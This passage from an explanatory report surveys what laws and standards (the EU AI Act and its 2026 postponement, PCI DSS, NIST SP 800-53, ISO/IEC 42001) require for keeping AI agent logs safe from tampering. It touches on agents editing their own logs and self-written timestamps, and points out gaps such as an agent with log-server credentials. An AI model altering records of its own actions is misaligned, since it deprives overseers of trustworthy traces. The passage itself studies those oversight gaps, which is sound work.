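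Forensic researchers disagree about whether to quantify uncertainty in digital evidence. *Digital Evidence Certainty Descriptors (DECDs)* argues that examiners should stop trying to quantify it and instead describe where it exists, because digital data may be too intricate to support reliable calculations. Critics reply that forensic science already has formal methods for quantifying uncertainty, and that these methods aren't flawed just because people find them difficult to use. For agent logs, a measured detection rate is worth reporting, but the initial probability of tampering is often little more than a guess. Readers can judge a clean result better if the investigator also lists the records searched, the kinds of tampering the search could detect, and the gaps.

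### What laws and standards require

The main legal duty to keep such logs in the European Union comes from the AI Act, but it does not apply yet. Article 12 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

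These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment entered into force on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. Sharif's proposed log format still refers to August 2026. It also says that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognized standards, but the adopted paragraph instead describes what the logs are for.

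Many agents will fall outside these rules even after 2027. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so ordinary coding agents often will not qualify. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it probably does not cover experiments like OpenAI's in July.

None of the three articles requires a log to be kept where the system cannot edit it. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it refers to attempts by unauthorized third parties. A company could therefore argue that a file its agent can edit meets the logging duty. A regulator might answer that such a file does not make the system traceable enough, and traceability is the stated purpose of the logs.

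General security standards go further. PCI DSS, the standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires them to protect audit logs from modification and to back them up promptly to a central server or another medium that is difficult to alter. NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, has a control for storing audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited, and NIST includes it in the baseline for high-impact federal systems. This control comes closest to Anderson's first requirement, but it covers only where entries are stored, so an agent with a password for the log server might still be able to reach them.

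Standards written for AI are less specific. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, organizations should decide when their systems log events, and logging should be on at least while a system is in use. The five trust levels in Sharif's draft rate how well an agent has proved its identity, so even the highest doesn't show that a record is true. The draft also forbids backdated timestamps, but the agent writes the timestamps itself and a verifier checks only that they never decrease. NIST's cybersecurity center has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The AI Act has no such requirement, and the center's call is not legally binding.
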